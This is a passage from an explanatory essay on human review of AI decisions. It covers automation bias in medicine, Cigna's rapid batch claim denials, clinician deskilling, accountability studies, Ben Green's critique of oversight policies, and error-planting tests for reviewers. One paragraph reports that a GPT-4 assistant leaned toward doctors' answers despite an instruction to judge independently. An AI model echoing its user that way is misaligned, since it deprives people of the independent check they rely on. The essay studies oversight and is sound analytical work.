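This is good for patients but a problem for anyone relying on the pathologist to catch the AI's errors. In at least two thirds of those errors, the pathologist would have made a mistake on the same case unaided, perhaps because the sample was ambiguous or the tumour rare. Concentrating harder on such a sample wouldn't help her much, and a panel that judged her by what a competent colleague would have seen might find nothing to blame her for.

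### Explanations and silence

Explanations of how an AI reached its answer have not reliably helped reviewers catch its errors so far. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though a fair number of them contained errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

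An explanation usually comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it can repeat the same mistake. If an AI misreads a kidney test, it may justify its recommended dose by citing the misread result. A link to the original laboratory report would be more useful because the doctor could check the result.

Another option is to withhold an AI's predictions when they are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on 259 American clinicians making treatment decisions. Inaccurate predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding those predictions restored part of it. However, the clinicians then became more likely not to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The problem appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before.

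### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

Outside experiments, reviewers may not look at the case at all. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna had a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. A computer compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, turned down 121,000 in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed.

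Dopke's refusals included a $350 claim from Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that 5% of patients would appeal, so the doctors who signed the refusals would seldom have heard about their mistakes.

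Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied nobody care, because it reviewed claims only after patients had been seen. The company also disputed that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Two members sued in California, alleging that Cigna had failed to review claims individually as state rules require, according to The Hospitalist.

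The system matched claims against a fixed list, so the case doesn't show how persuasive a modern AI can be. But a doctor signed each refusal, and automation bias played little part, because nothing on the doctors' screens could have changed their minds.

Cigna allowed more time for some other reviews. An article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, reports that company dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not review the cases well in that time.

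### Learning from mistakes and losing skills

Reviewers who see the results of their decisions may still not learn where the AI goes wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors an AI that labeled fictitious patients as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not, although the treatment worked equally well for both groups. The doctors saw the outcome after treating each patient, yet they struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

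Relying on an AI might also erode the skill a reviewer needs to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of clinics that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. Before then, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The study was observational, so the drop may partly reflect differences between the patients.

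A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they had the AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. The difference between the first and last figures was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The rate for experienced doctors hardly changed. A drop as steep as the Polish one would be just outside the range that the Norwegian results allow for either group, although the two studies counted different things and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The possibility that reviewers lose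 skill is a reason to keep testing them without the AI, but this evidence does not justify assuming that they have lost it.

### Reaching a view first

The mock jurors who judged radiologists were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan alone before seeing the AI's result. It is less clear that working in this order produces better decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either at the start of a difficult case or after writing down their own answers. Doctors who consulted it at the start averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion.

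The difference between the two routines was not significant overall. The doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. The AI alone averaged 87% according to the paper's results section (90% in the abstract), so neither group clearly improved on it. Everett and colleagues also recount an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which doctors using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone.

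Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's advice, so their study favours doctors who listen to the AI early. A doctor who commits to an answer first may be less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is good or bad. The transcripts also suggest that the AI leaned towards the doctor's answer whenever it could see it, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions would have to stop the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers before giving their own.

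### Whether accountability makes people check

Professional discipline is based on the assumption that people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in a study published in 2000. Participants made fewer automation errors if the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

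Accountability was less clearly effective with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, so the experiment can't show whether feeling accountable made pilots careful or careful pilots tend to feel accountable. The pilots may also have already felt as responsible as an experimenter could make them feel.

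Accountability seems to matter more when a decision aid is visibly unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, unless they had been made accountable. However, *Do the Right Thing*, an older experiment on managerial decisions, found that accountable people became more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate.

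People check less partly because they feel less responsible for a task they share. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, explains that this happens when people share work with automated systems as well as with colleagues. Holding reviewers accountable could counteract this, but much depends on what their employer holds them accountable for. Cigna, for example, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they cleared cases.

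The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A threat of discipline might persuade reviewers to do that work, but making corrections easier would probably take fewer resources. Neither will help reviewers see errors they would have made themselves.

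### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a dubious algorithm because a person will be watching it, and when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Letting people override an algorithm does not guarantee better decisions either. Green's examples include judges whose departures from risk assessments did harm.

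Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the proposal. In 2025, Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

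A weak check can still be worth having, though nobody should rely on it alone. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong. Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks, such as what an applicant said on the telephone, and a person who has been refused a flat needs somebody who can listen.

Green could accept all of this. He objects to treating the existence of a reviewer as a reason to trust the system, and the experiments support that objection. His remedy is harder to assess, because an agency can rubber-stamp a justification just as a reviewer can a recommendation. The remedy would at least make the agency collect evidence about its own reviewers, which few of the laws on human review require.

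### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the esophagus, doctors disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Something similar seems to have happened in the lung trial. The pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong in 460 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the AI had been right in 366 of those 460.

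Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions on 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. Its reviewer would get 100 wrong by herself, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She will disagree with the AI 116 times and be right in only 18. If she overrules it every time they disagree, she removes 18 errors and adds 98.

If she defers to the AI whenever they disagree, she lets 18 bad decisions through, yet it would be odd to call her careless for doing so when the AI is right more often than she is. She can usefully refer the 116 disagreements for a closer look. If a specialist with more time gets 90% of them right, about 14 errors remain, including two that both she and the AI missed. That total is lower than the number of errors the AI makes alone. Her duty would then be to report her doubts, not to be right about them, and her employer would have to provide someone to receive them. Referral helps less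 when the same cases are difficult for both people and AI, as they were in the lung trial.

Long tasks are also hard to review because a reviewer may have time to check only a few of the steps. Suppose an AI agent works overnight on a report about a company that a bank may lend to. It takes 200 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of error, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. In the morning, a loan officer has an hour to decide whether to approve the polished report. If one step is wrong and she checks ten at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. Redoing the whole task would take far longer than an hour, and she would make mistakes of her own.

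A loan officer reading an AI agent's report would do better to check the few facts the loan depends on, such as the company's debts, against records the agent didn't write. Even this check comes too late if the agent has already sent emails or moved money. The bank would have to decide beforehand where the agent must stop and wait for approval. The person who sets those limits has more control over the outcome than the officer who reads the report.

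### What effective review requires

Reviewers need time, as the Cigna reviews show, though the experiments don't establish how many minutes are enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the rate of wrong changes at about 7% but made the errors larger. A minimum review time would stop the worst abuses, but a regulator still wouldn't know whether the review worked.

Independent information matters more, because a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with. But Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them and usually followed the aid instead, so using the information has to be part of the routine. For example, the reviewer could be required to enter the figure from the original document before she can approve the decision.

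An error rate helps a reviewer only if she can use it to identify which cases to doubt. For example, a radiologist who is warned that an AI is less reliable on small bleeds in older patients knows which scans to check more closely.

The most direct test is to plant errors. A firm could slip recommendations it knows are wrong into its reviewers' queues, count how many they catch, and remove the rest before they affect anyone. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If competent reviewers with the usual time and files catch 45 out of 50 planted errors of some kind, a reviewer who misses a similar error should have to explain why. If they catch only ten, the firm should have to explain the miss instead. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the firm would need to model them on mistakes its system has made, including some that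 its reviewers missed.
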